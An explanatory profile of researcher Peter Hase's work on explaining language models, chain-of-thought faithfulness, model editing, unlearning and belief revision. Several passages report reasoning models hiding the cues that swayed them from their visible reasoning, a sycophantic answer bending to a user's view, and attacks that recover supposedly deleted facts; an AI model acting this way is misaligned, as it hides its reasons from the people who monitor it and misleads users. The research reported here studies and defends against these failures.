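# Peter Hase on model editing, belief revision and easy-to-hard generalization

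## Peter Hase's career and his work on explaining models

Peter Hase is an AI safety researcher who works on explaining and controlling the behaviour of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. His best-known papers are about whether researchers can find and rewrite a single fact inside a model, what a rational change of belief would look like in a model, and whether people can train a model for tasks they cannot grade. Much of his other work, from his early doctoral papers to one published in 2026, deals with the more basic question of how to tell whether an explanation of a model's behaviour is any good.

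Hase studied statistics at Duke University, where his thesis adviser was Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who argues for models that people can read directly (TWIML podcast, *Peter Hase*). In 2019 he joined the natural language processing lab at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC), where Mohit Bansal supervised his PhD. His website lists summer internships at Meta's research lab FAIR in 2021, Google Research in 2022 and the Allen Institute for AI in 2023. He graduated in 2024 and began a residency at Anthropic, which makes Claude, where he worked with Sam Bowman. In July 2025, Hase (2025) announced two visiting positions, one at the research funder Schmidt Sciences and one with Christopher Potts in Stanford's language processing group. He still holds the Stanford position, and his title at Schmidt Sciences is now Senior Science Associate (Schmidt Sciences, *Peter Hase*).

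At Schmidt Sciences, Hase works on two grant programmes. One is a pilot in AI interpretability, the study of how models arrive at their outputs. In its 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for methods that detect deceptive behaviour in language models and steer models away from it. The methods had to outperform baselines that have no access to a model's internals. The other programme, Science of Trustworthy AI, funds technical research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of the most advanced systems. Its grants are larger, with one tier of up to $1 million and another of $1 million to $5 million. The first aim of its research agenda is to explain and forecast why models still learn the wrong goals despite current safety measures.

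### How a language model works

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The computation depends on the model's weights, millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts bit by bit. Most of the models in Hase's work are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from this list and adds it back in, so the final list is the sum of the token's initial list and every layer's update. The model computes its prediction from that final list.

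People adapt a trained model to a task in two main ways. Fine-tuning continues the training on new examples, which changes the weights. When prompting with examples, the user puts a few solved problems into the input before the new one, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights.

### Testing explanations by prediction

By 2020 researchers had published many algorithms for explaining a model's decisions, often with case studies that looked convincing. Hase recalls in his *Research Statement* from the Anthropic period that some of these methods later failed basic checks, for instance by giving similar explanations for a trained network and one with random weights. He and Bansal wanted a harder test, so they turned to simulatability, a measure Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim had proposed in 2017. A model is simulatable when a person can predict what it will do on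 new inputs. If an explanation conveys something true about the model, people should predict better after reading it.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran two versions of this test. In the forward version, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs on the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual version, participants saw an input, the model's output and an altered copy of the input, and predicted the output for the copy, first without and then with an explanation of the original output. The model was right on exactly half of the data, so participants could not score well just by solving the task themselves.

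The participants were 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. They gave 2,166 responses about small neural networks that judged either whether a movie review was positive or whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, based on a personal record. Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation. LIME fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour around one input and lists the features with the most weight. Anchor looks for a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the output almost always stays the same. The Decision Boundary method shows a short series of edits that flips the output. The Prototype method uses a network that classifies inputs by their resemblance to stored cases, and shows the closest case. Composite combines all four.

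The table shows how much participants' accuracy changed, in percentage points, once they had the explanations. The first two columns and the last two divide the same responses differently.

| Method | Movie reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 | +11.25 | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | +9.53 |
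| Decision Boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Of these figures, only those for LIME on income records (p = .014) and Prototype on the counterfactual test (p = .032) are statistically significant. Even these call for some caution, since twenty comparisons at the 5 percent level would produce about one such result by chance. No group repeated the test without explanations, so some of any gain could come from seeing the material a second time. The margins of error are about 8 to 13 points in either direction, so methods that showed no clear benefit here may still help somewhat. Hase's later summary in the research statement, that several popular methods "failed to improve causal understanding", is a little stronger than these results support. The study does show that the methods gave no large, dependable benefits on the networks tested,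 which were far simpler than a modern language model.

In one failed item, the model had rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor explained this with the single word "bittersweet". The altered sentence had "teary" in place of "bittersweet", along with two other changes, and the model rated it negative. Anchor's rule covers only sentences that contain "bittersweet", so it did not help predict this change.

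Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the model's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher-rated explanations were more useful. On movie reviews, a rise from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Composite explanations were among the best rated in both domains but had no measurable effect on prediction, which casts doubt on evaluations that only ask people whether they like an explanation.

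When a model explains itself in words, simulation tests run into a new difficulty: the explanation may simply give the answer away. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, built a score to deal with this. They trained a second language model, the simulator, to predict the first model's output $\hat{y}$. The simulator makes three attempts at each example: from the input $x$ and the explanation $\hat{e}$ together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. Success on the last attempt marks the explanation as leaking ($k=1$, otherwise $k=0$). The benefit of an explanation is the simulator's success with it minus its success without it. The score averages this benefit within the leaking and the non-leaking group separately, and then takes the midpoint:

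$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}\Big(\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i,\hat{e}_i]-\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i]\Big), \qquad \text{LAS}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{LAS}_0+\text{LAS}_1\right)$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the simulator predicts correctly and 0 otherwise, and $n_k$ is the size of the group. The equal weighting matters because most explanations leak the answer, including good ones. In the two datasets that Hase and colleagues used, about 85 and 97 percent of the human-written explanations leaked it, so the rest would barely affect a plain average.

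The correction changes the results a lot. On SNLI, a dataset of logical inference questions, one method let the simulator predict the model with 99.97 percent accuracy, but its adjusted score was 4.34 points. Another scored −15.83 because its non-leaking explanations led the simulator to wrong predictions. The best method generated a separate explanation for every possible answer before choosing one. It scored 6.74 on SNLI and 10.32 on commonsense questions, roughly level with human explanations, which scored 4.31 and 14.73.

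It is less clear how well a simulator can stand in for a human reader. Three of the researchers did the simulator's task themselves on 600 examples. Their judgements of leakage correlated fairly well with the simulator's (0.53), but their scores for individual explanations correlated only moderately (0.29). Paid raters tended to prefer explanations that leaked. Hase and colleagues also trained the explaining model and the simulator together, rewarding helpful explanations and penalising leaks. The more stable of their two training methods significantly improved one of four scores.

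Hase also worked on another type of explanation, feature-importance scores, which rate each word of an input by how much the model's confidence drops when that word is removed. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), Hase, Xie and Bansal objected that models are never trained on texts with words removed, so a model's output on them partly depends on accidents such as its random starting weights. They proposed adding such texts to the training data. In the same year, Hase and Shen reviewed 70 interpretability papers on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, and warned that grading explanations by how closely they resemble human ones rewards plausibility and may favour deceptive methods.

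### Whether stated reasoning is faithful

That warning has since become more pressing. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought, and both people and monitoring software check this text for signs of trouble. These checks are useful only if the text is faithful, meaning that it reports what led to the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that it often is not, and that models interpreted the evidence selectively to reach a conclusion that seemed fixed in advance. While at Anthropic, Hase co-wrote *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) with Yanda Chen and others. The paper examined whether reasoning models, which produce long chains of thought, mention the cues in a prompt that influence them, and found that they don't always do so.

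*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a later paper by other researchers, covers 12 open-weight reasoning models and 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4 percent of these cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its thinking text but not in its visible answer. In another 11.8 percent, neither text mentioned the hint, so no one could have detected its influence by reading the reasoning.

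At Stanford, Hase turned the simulation test into a training method. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) add a cue to a question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and record the model's reasoning and answer. A simulator reads both and predicts what the model would answer without the cue. If the prediction is correct, the reasoning counts as faithful. If not, the model rewrites its reasoning, usually to admit the cue's influence, until the simulator succeeds or ten attempts have failed. Training then makes the faithful versions more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely. The model can still follow the cue, as long as its reasoning acknowledges doing so.

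In one test, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut, and the prompt adds that the user thinks it was not. After training, the model argues that eating it was inconsiderate, then writes "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answers that it was not wrong.

On SNLI, the simulator caught 87 percent of the cue-driven answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, up from 12 percent, with false alarms below 3 percent. The low false-alarm rate matters as much as the increase, because a model that had only learned to mention every cue would cause false alarms constantly. The effect also extended to cues that Hase and Potts had kept out of training.

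The gains were much smaller when the comparison was a freely generated variant of the question instead of a cue, with the simulator's accuracy rising by about 2 points. They were also smaller for cues against an answer. In a run with a large Qwen model, a combined score for catches and false alarms rose from 53 to 57 percent for these cues, compared with 34 to 72 percent for cues in favour of an answer. Training on cues did not transfer to generated variants, nor did training on variants transfer to cues. So far the models seem to have learned to report one kind of influence, and Hase and Potts leave open whether the method can produce anything like general introspection.

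### His view of the field

In *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, a 2024 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Filan asked Hase how interpretability research was going. Hase said that he tends to sound optimistic to outsiders and a little pessimistic to colleagues, with whom he ends up discussing the false starts. He called the work basic science, since researchers were still building both tools that might catch safety failures and evaluations to show which tools work. His public talks are more hopeful. In *AI Safety Through Interpretable and Controllable Language Models*, Hase (2025) told a Chicago audience that the field is "well beyond the point" of treating AI systems as black boxes.

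Hase told Filan that the best argument for interpretability is that tests can't catch every problem. They show whether a model gives the right answers but seldom how it got them, and nobody can test every situation in which people will use the model. Hase makes the same case in a section he wrote for *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024). He adds there that every existing interpretability method has problems that limit its use for assuring safety. One is that models may not use human concepts at all.

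Hase named two traps for researchers. They may keep studying individual mechanisms and never reach a description general enough to keep pace with the models. Or they may treat the models as far too human and rational, and forget how alien they are. In his own papers on whether models have beliefs, Hase tries to escape the first trap, at some risk of falling into the second.

Filan also asked Hase how his research on interpretability and model editing relates to his work on scalable oversight, the supervision of models on tasks whose results people cannot reliably check. Hase answered that "it's not a very deep connection" and that he had "really stretched" in talks to tie them together. He said a good segue for a talk is that editing is for cases where people know which behaviour they want, while oversight is for cases where they do not know how to supervise it.

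## Does knowing where a fact is stored show where to edit it?

Model editing changes a trained model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one fact while unrelated answers stay the same. Developers could use it to fix an error or update an outdated answer without retraining the model. Localization means identifying the parts of the model responsible for a fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and Bansal, with Been Kim and Asma Ghandeharioun of Google Research, tested the natural idea of editing those parts and found that a well-known localization method gave almost no guidance on where to edit.

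### ROME and Causal Tracing

The idea had motivated ROME, an editing method that Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published in 2022. In each layer of a transformer, attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) explains that ROME treats an MLP as a memory with keys and values. The MLP's first weight matrix computes a key from the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and the second returns the matching value, such as Paris. ROME slightly changes the second matrix so that the same key returns a different value. Its successor, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

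In GPT-J, a 28-layer model, ROME edits layer 6 by default. Meng and colleagues chose early-to-middle layers because their localization method, Causal Tracing, pointed there on average. It works as follows for the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. Run the model on the intact prompt and save its internal representations. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the numbers that encode "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
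3. Run the noisy prompt once more, but at one token and one layer, put back the representation from the intact run.
4. Let the remaining layers compute as usual, and see how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

The fractional tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{intact}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

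Suppose restoring one representation raises the probability to 0.40 (an invented figure). The effect is then (0.40 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or about 0.43. An effect of 0 means restoring the representation made no difference, and 1 means it fully recovered the original probability. In practice, Hase and colleagues restored the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers at a time and scored each layer by the largest effect across all tokens.

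### The test on individual facts

Hase told Filan that the team did not set out to check the earlier analysis. Although its averages replicated well, about 20 percent of the facts seemed to be stored in later layers. Editing the later layers for those facts looked like an easy way to improve ROME, but the edits kept working better in the early layers.

Hase and colleagues therefore compared tracing and editing fact by fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J could complete correctly, taken from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs short prompts with a true and a false answer. For each fact, they used ROME to insert the false answer, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden, at nine layers, one layer at a time. Their main measure of success was the rewrite score, which is how much the edit raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase.

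Edits at layer 6 did not work better for facts that tracing located at that layer. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success there was −0.13, slightly negative where a good guide would give a positive value, and it was close to zero at most layers. Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in edit success each factor could explain (R²). The choice of layer alone gave an R² of 0.947, and the tracing effect alone gave 0.016. Both together gave 0.948, so once the layer is known, tracing explains only about a tenth of a percentage point more of the variation.

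ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation within most layers for tracing to explain. The paraphrase score, which measures whether an edit carries over to rewordings of the prompt, is a better check. The choice of layer explained only 27.9 percent of the variation in that score, yet tracing added just 2.4 percentage points.

Even in the 74 of 652 cases where the tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, tracing added only 0.2 points. This weakens another possible objection, that a model spreads each fact so widely that an edit at any layer will hit part of it. The main result also held for a second dataset, for GPT2-XL, and for a localization method that sets representations to zero instead of restoring them.

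### Editing tasks that resemble tracing

Inserting a false answer is quite different from restoring a true one, so Hase and colleagues designed four variants of the editing task that more closely resemble tracing. They tested each with ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of one layer or five. The table shows the most that tracing added to the explained variation in the rewrite score under any of these methods.

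| Task | Aim of the edit | Most that tracing added (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original task) | Make a false answer likely | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | Make the model give the answer it gave to the noisy prompt | 1.5 |
| Fact Erasure | Make the true answer unlikely | 0.3 |
| Fact Amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | Make the true answer likely on the noisy prompt | 3.2 |

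The low figure for erasure is perhaps the most surprising, since one would expect the location of a fact to matter for removing it.

Fact Forcing has little practical use, but it has the same input, target answer and goal as Causal Tracing. When five layers were fine-tuned for this task, the choice of layer alone explained 63.4 percent of the variation in edit success, and the tracing results explained a further 3.2 points. Comparing the tasks, Hase and colleagues conclude that it is the noisy input that strengthens the link between tracing results and edit success. They do not explain why the link is still so weak.

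A likely reason is that tracing restores something the model already computed from the intact prompt. It can only help at a layer where that information was present. Editing changes the weights, and the optimiser can use any change at the chosen layer that produces the right answer, whether or not the layer held the fact before.

### What the result means

Information about a fact builds up gradually in the residual stream, layer by layer, so Hase and colleagues hypothesize in the paper that a strong edit at one layer might override what the others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Hase told Filan that if a fact seems to be stored at layer 10, editing layer 5 or layer 15 often works too. He called the explanation for this speculative.

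If layers were this interchangeable, swapping them should do little harm. Sumu Zhao and colleagues tested this on BERT, an earlier language model. As Hase recalled their numbers, swapping two adjacent layers lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points, and swapping the first and last lowered it by about 30 points, from 80 or 90. Some researchers take the first number as a sign that layers are surprisingly swappable. Hase thinks 3 points is a lot, and finds it strange that information could enter at layer 5 or layer 15 with the same effect when the layers in between depend on what they receive. The findings may conflict less than he suggests, because a swap disturbs everything the two layers do, for every input, while an edit only has to change one answer.

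Another explanation is that Causal Tracing shows where a model's representations carry a fact while it processes a prompt, whereas editing shows where a change to the weights will alter the output. Tracing could therefore locate a fact correctly and still be little help in choosing which weights to edit. This matters beyond ROME because many researchers had checked their localization claims by editing the part of the model they had identified and seeing whether the behaviour changed.

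*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows that this check can be misleading. Earlier work had linked truthfulness to 16 of the 1,024 attention heads (the separate units that make up attention) in a model with 7 billion parameters. With a simple edit, these 16 heads did much better than random sets of 16. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set, random sets often did just as well as the original 16, and about as well as training the full model. Five of 24 randomly chosen single heads did as well. These edits target a general tendency rather than individual facts, so the results don't show where facts are stored. They do suggest that a successful edit is only weak evidence that the edited part was responsible.

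Filan suggested, more radically, that a fact may not be stored in any single place. Hase called the idea of localized information potentially naive and said that "we've probably disproved that." This goes further than the paper, which still treats tracing as informative about where representations contain facts. A fact may still be stored in one place, and an edit that works elsewhere may simply override it.

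Hase proposes that the next step is to work out circuits, which are complete accounts of how information passes through the network to produce a behaviour. Researchers would need to find which components are necessary and which are sufficient, and how one layer writes information that another moves or combines with something else. He hopes such causal models will eventually lead to better editing.

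It is uncertain how far the 2023 result extends. The models tested, GPT-J with 6 billion parameters and the smaller GPT2-XL, are far smaller than current models, and the prompts were short English statements of simple facts. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that most editing research still focuses on such facts because they are the easiest to work with. Other kinds of knowledge may behave differently. *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning* (2025), a proof-of-concept study, found that factual recall was localized but associative reasoning was spread across the model.

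### Does finer localization help?

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) give the most substantial reply in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They accept the doubts about Causal Tracing but not the broader pessimism about localization. They found that editing the parts that Causal Tracing selects was often no better than fine-tuning the whole model, and they think this is because such methods only measure effects on the output. When a model recalls an athlete's sport, certain MLP layers first look up the sport and add it to the representation of the name. Later components extract it and turn it into an answer. Guo and colleagues argue that output-based methods favour the extraction stage, and an edit there can leave the fact in the model, where a different question can still bring it out.

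To find the lookup stage, they trained simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the model's internal activations, and selected the layers where accuracy rose sharply. They then edited three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to change the sports of 16 or 64 athletes, and tested the edits with multiple-choice questions, a format they had not used for editing. The models chose the new answer more than 40 percent more often after edits to the lookup layers than after any of the other edits.

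In another test, Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the original answers for half of the athletes and checked whether the original answers for the other half also came back. Up to 63 percent of the old information returned after edits guided by Causal Tracing, compared with about 20 percent after lookup edits. Lookup edits did not always have an advantage. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player, for example, most of the locations they tried editing worked about equally well.

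This leaves the 2023 finding intact, because the two studies measured different things. Hase and colleagues mainly tested whether the new answer appears, which ROME can achieve by editing almost any layer. Guo and colleagues tested whether the old answer is really gone, and location does seem to matter for that. In the sports tests, they also chose layers for a whole type of fact, whereas the 2023 study used tracing to locate each fact individually. Guo and colleagues' result fits Hase's hope that a fuller causal account would help with editing, and they thank him for his advice.

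*Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons to edit, which disturbs unrelated facts less than editing whole layers. *The Anatomy of an Edit* compares successful and failed edits and finds that attention in the middle and later layers does most to promote the new answer. An edit to an early MLP may therefore depend heavily on later components.

### Deleting facts from a model

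Whether an edit removes the old answer matters most when the information is private or dangerous. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, argue that the ideal approach is to delete such information directly from the weights. Safety training usually teaches a model to decline certain questions, but the model may still have the knowledge. Patil and colleagues consider it a problem if a model can describe how to make a bioweapon and only declines to. Deletion would also protect models with public weights, since anyone with the right skills can examine their internals.

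In their threat model, an attacker either has the model's weights or can only send prompts. The attack succeeds if the deleted answer appears anywhere in a small set of candidates, 20 in the main tests. This standard is sensible because someone stealing an account can try several passwords, and a person who asked a company to remove their phone number would hardly be satisfied if it still appeared in a list of ten.

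Patil and colleagues used ROME to delete facts from GPT-J. By the usual measures, the edits worked and did little damage to other knowledge, but attacks with access to the weights recovered the answer up to 38 percent of the time, and attacks through prompts up to 29 percent. With MEMIT on another dataset, the attack success rate reached 89 percent. The best defence cut the success rate of attacks on the ROME-edited weights from 38 to 2.4 percent, but attacks through prompts still succeeded 28 percent of the time. They call deletion "a tractable but difficult problem" and suggest that defences may always lag behind new attacks. The test facts were harmless and had one-token answers, so the exact rates may not apply to complex information such as a laboratory procedure.

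Hase also discussed the importance of deleting sensitive information from weights in TWIML AI's *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in LLMs with Peter Hase* (2024). That year he contributed to a broader review of machine unlearning, the attempt to remove unwanted data or abilities from a model while keeping the rest. In it, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, describe a common way to set up the problem:

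$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_f)\in D_f}\big[\ell(y_f\mid x;\theta)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\ell$ for its error on an example. The first term trains the model to give a new response $y_f$, such as "I don't know", to the prompts in the forget set $D_f$. The second preserves its answers on the retain set $D_r$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The formula does not specify which related facts the model should also forget, and Liu and colleagues note that this is often hard to decide.

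They expect unlearning to become a valuable tool for making models trustworthy, but only if researchers change how they approach it. They call for tests in which someone tries to recover the unlearned information, because existing methods often fail such tests. They also favour using localization to guide unlearning, and list Causal Tracing among the ways to do it. This is slightly at odds with the 2023 result, although their reasons also include efficiency and easier maintenance. The review has many co-authors, so it is only a rough guide to Hase's own view.

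*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the field as "in its early stages", with basic problems in defining, evaluating and applying unlearning. One promising approach is to decide in advance where the unwanted knowledge will be stored. The method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) steers it into chosen weights during initial training, so that developers can remove those weights afterwards. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did with RMU, an unlearning method for models that are already trained. But developers have to know what they want to remove before they train the model.

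## What rational belief revision would require of a language model

Someone who learns that a colleague studied in Lisbon, not Madrid, will probably also change their guess about which languages she speaks. Belief revision is the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should make such changes. Editing a language model so that it gives one new answer, and nothing else changes, does much less than a rational agent would. But it is not obvious that a language model should meet the same standard as a person, or that it has any beliefs to revise.

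### Do language models have beliefs?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought it fine to ascribe beliefs to anything whose behaviour we can explain well by combining beliefs with desires. On this view a belief is just a state that carries information, so even a thermostat has beliefs.

In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), Hase and seven co-authors discussed this view but also looked for consistency. A model that believes a viper is a vertebrate should also agree that vipers are vertebrates and that a viper has a brain. The models they tested were only partly consistent. They answered paraphrased questions consistently 69.5 percent of the time on one dataset and only 25.8 percent on another. Their answers were consistent with 85.6 percent of the tested implications but only 16.5 percent of the contrapositives. If being a vertebrate implies having a brain, for example, the contrapositive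 is that having no brain implies not being a vertebrate. A model that understood the implications should have done about equally well on both.

The team also trained a separate network to compute weight updates that would carry over to paraphrases and implied facts but leave unrelated facts unchanged. According to Hase, earlier methods had failed completely at editing several facts in a row. The experiments showed that inserting a falsehood is easier than correcting a model's mistake. Hase, Diab and colleagues (2023) dropped the question of whether models have beliefs from the title of the final version, *Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models*.

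Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are language models rational?* that having beliefs takes more than carrying information about the world or representing it. Thomas Hofweber, a philosopher at UNC, led the work, and Hase and Bansal were among the co-authors. Tracks in the snow carry information about passing animals, but the snow doesn't know anything about them. Imagining something is a way of representing it, but someone who isn't head chef at a French restaurant can imagine being one without making a mistake. They would be mistaken to believe it, because a belief is supposed to be true.

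By this standard, a model that has only learned to predict text has no beliefs. The function of its internal states is to help predict the next token, whether or not they are true. Further training can change this. When human raters reward truthful answers, being true becomes part of the states' function, and Hofweber and colleagues think that such states can be beliefs. The same may apply to a model that receives camera input, or to one trained on texts chosen for their truth. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that raters can only reward what they themselves believe to be true.

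Filan asked Hase why it should matter whether beliefs aim at truth, if Dennett's account already helps researchers predict what a model will do. Hase replied that the predictions are less noisy when beliefs aim at truth, because an observer can then separate what a system believes from what it wants. He added that human beliefs may not always meet this standard, since parts of the mind distort them to serve other goals. Hase concedes quite a lot to Dennett here, because he defends the aim at truth as useful for prediction.

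Dennett's view also has the advantage that researchers can test it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They put 16 different prompts to the models about every case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then tried to account for all of a model's answers about a case with a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, its supposed degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, they assumed

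$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \text{logit}(z) = \log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

Here $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are constants for each prompt, so a stronger belief always pushes a given decision in the same direction. For highly capable models, the number inferred from some answers explained roughly 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the others. Adding a second number did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models' answers were much less predictable. This is good evidence that Dennett's approach works for the best current models, at least on questions with two possible answers, but it does not show that their internal states aim at truth.

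### Coherence and strength of belief

People hold beliefs more or less strongly, and philosophers call this strength credence and express it as a probability. A model's next-token probabilities are not credences, because they are about words and not about claims. Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to get from one to the other. They ask the model whether a claim $p$ is the case, then compare the total probability of all assenting replies, $as(p)$, with that of all dissenting replies, $ds(p)$:

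$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.60 to replies that affirm a claim, 0.20 to replies that deny it, and 0.20 to evasive replies. Its credence in the claim, excluding evasive replies, is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.20), or 0.75. The measure depends on the model answering sincerely, so it would not work for a model that has learned to lie.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that the credences of a truth-seeking model should obey the laws of probability. They rely on a 1998 proof by the philosopher James Joyce, in which each credence incurs a penalty equal to its squared distance from the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). A model with a credence of 0.7 that it will rain and 0.6 that it will not has a total penalty of 0.45 if it rains and 0.65 if it stays dry. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1, would reduce these penalties to 0.405 and 0.605,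 so they are more accurate whether or not it rains.

This argument covers beliefs held at one time. The most common standard for changing beliefs over time is Bayesian, where an agent starts with prior credences and updates them on new evidence by Bayes' theorem. Hofweber and colleagues think this standard does not yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model to update on. When a developer edits a model, the model has no reasons for the change. But its other beliefs should still fit with the new belief, whatever caused it.

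### Twelve problems with model editing

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, describe twelve obstacles to this goal, in three groups.

| Group | Problem | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the task | Background beliefs | What follows from a new fact depends on what the model already believes |
| | Many possible worlds | A new fact may fit several different states of the world |
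| | Complete corrigibility | Some edits that a model should accept have unknown consequences |
| | Missing context | An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" comes with no source or evidence |
| | Coherence at all cost | Working out every consequence takes computation that an agent needs for other goals |
| Building benchmarks | Labelling what follows | Experts may disagree on how likely a new vertebrate species is to be venomous |
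| | Vague claims | People can argue endlessly about whether half of Americans live "paycheck to paycheck" |
| | Correcting errors | Most tests make true answers false, while real mistakes differ between models |
| Assuming editable beliefs | Agents or agent simulators | A model may express the beliefs of many different speakers |
| | Agents or databases | A database has no aim of its own to be consistent |
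| | No learned way to update | Learning to predict fixed text may not teach a model to revise beliefs |
| | Editing credences | A model can express 80 percent confidence in its probabilities or in its wording |

The raven paradox shows why background beliefs matter. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so seeing a green apple seems to support a claim about ravens. How much depends on the number of objects still unseen. If every raven so far was black and the apple is the last unobserved object in the world, the claim is certain. If billions of objects remain, the apple provides almost no support. Two rational agents with different beliefs about how many objects remain can therefore draw different conclusions from the same observation. When a model reacts strangely to an edit, it may have revised its beliefs badly, or it may have drawn a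 reasonable conclusion from background beliefs that the testers don't share. Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had taken this into account.

Often there is no single right answer to test for. Suppose a developer edits a model to say that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from some third country. The philosopher David Lewis proposed looking for the possible world most similar to the actual one, but it is hard to say which of these that is, and therefore what probability the edited model should give to Obama being American. The problem is common because denying almost any fact leaves several alternatives. For example, an edit saying that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't settle where they do live.

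Another difficulty is deciding how compliant a model should be. A corrigible system lets people change it even when it has an incentive to resist. A completely corrigible model would accept any edit, even that the moon is made of cheese. No developer would want this edit, but it would be a good test of whether a method can change a belief on which many others depend. However, nobody knows what else the model should believe after the edit. One possibility is that the Apollo missions brought back cheese and told the public it was rock.

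Developers also want models to resist some changes. A chatbot should not adopt every falsehood a user types in, and ideally a model would resist fine-tuning that removes its safety training. Current tests include no standard for when a model should accept a change and when it should refuse, and edit requests don't come with a source that could help with that decision. Letting developers edit the weights while limiting users to prompts would remove some of this conflict, but that limit is impossible to enforce once the weights are public. In other work with Elias Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, Hase has trained models to express confidence that better matches their accuracy, and to accept persuasion towards right answers while resisting persuasion towards wrong ones.

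It may also be unclear whose beliefs an edit changes. Language models learn from the writing of many people, and some researchers see them as agent simulators, which imitate whichever speaker fits the context. Hase gave Filan the example of a model that answers one wording of a question like an educated liberal and another like a conservative expert. The answers conflict, but both may be accurate imitations. An edit might change what one of these speakers says without changing what the other says. Training for truthfulness seems to make models more like a single agent, though no one knows how much. An edit could therefore fail because of the editing method, the model's general incoherence, or its tendency to imitate different speakers. The predictability that Smolin and Wilder found in capable models is some evidence against pure simulation, but their prompts varied the type of question and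 not the apparent speaker.

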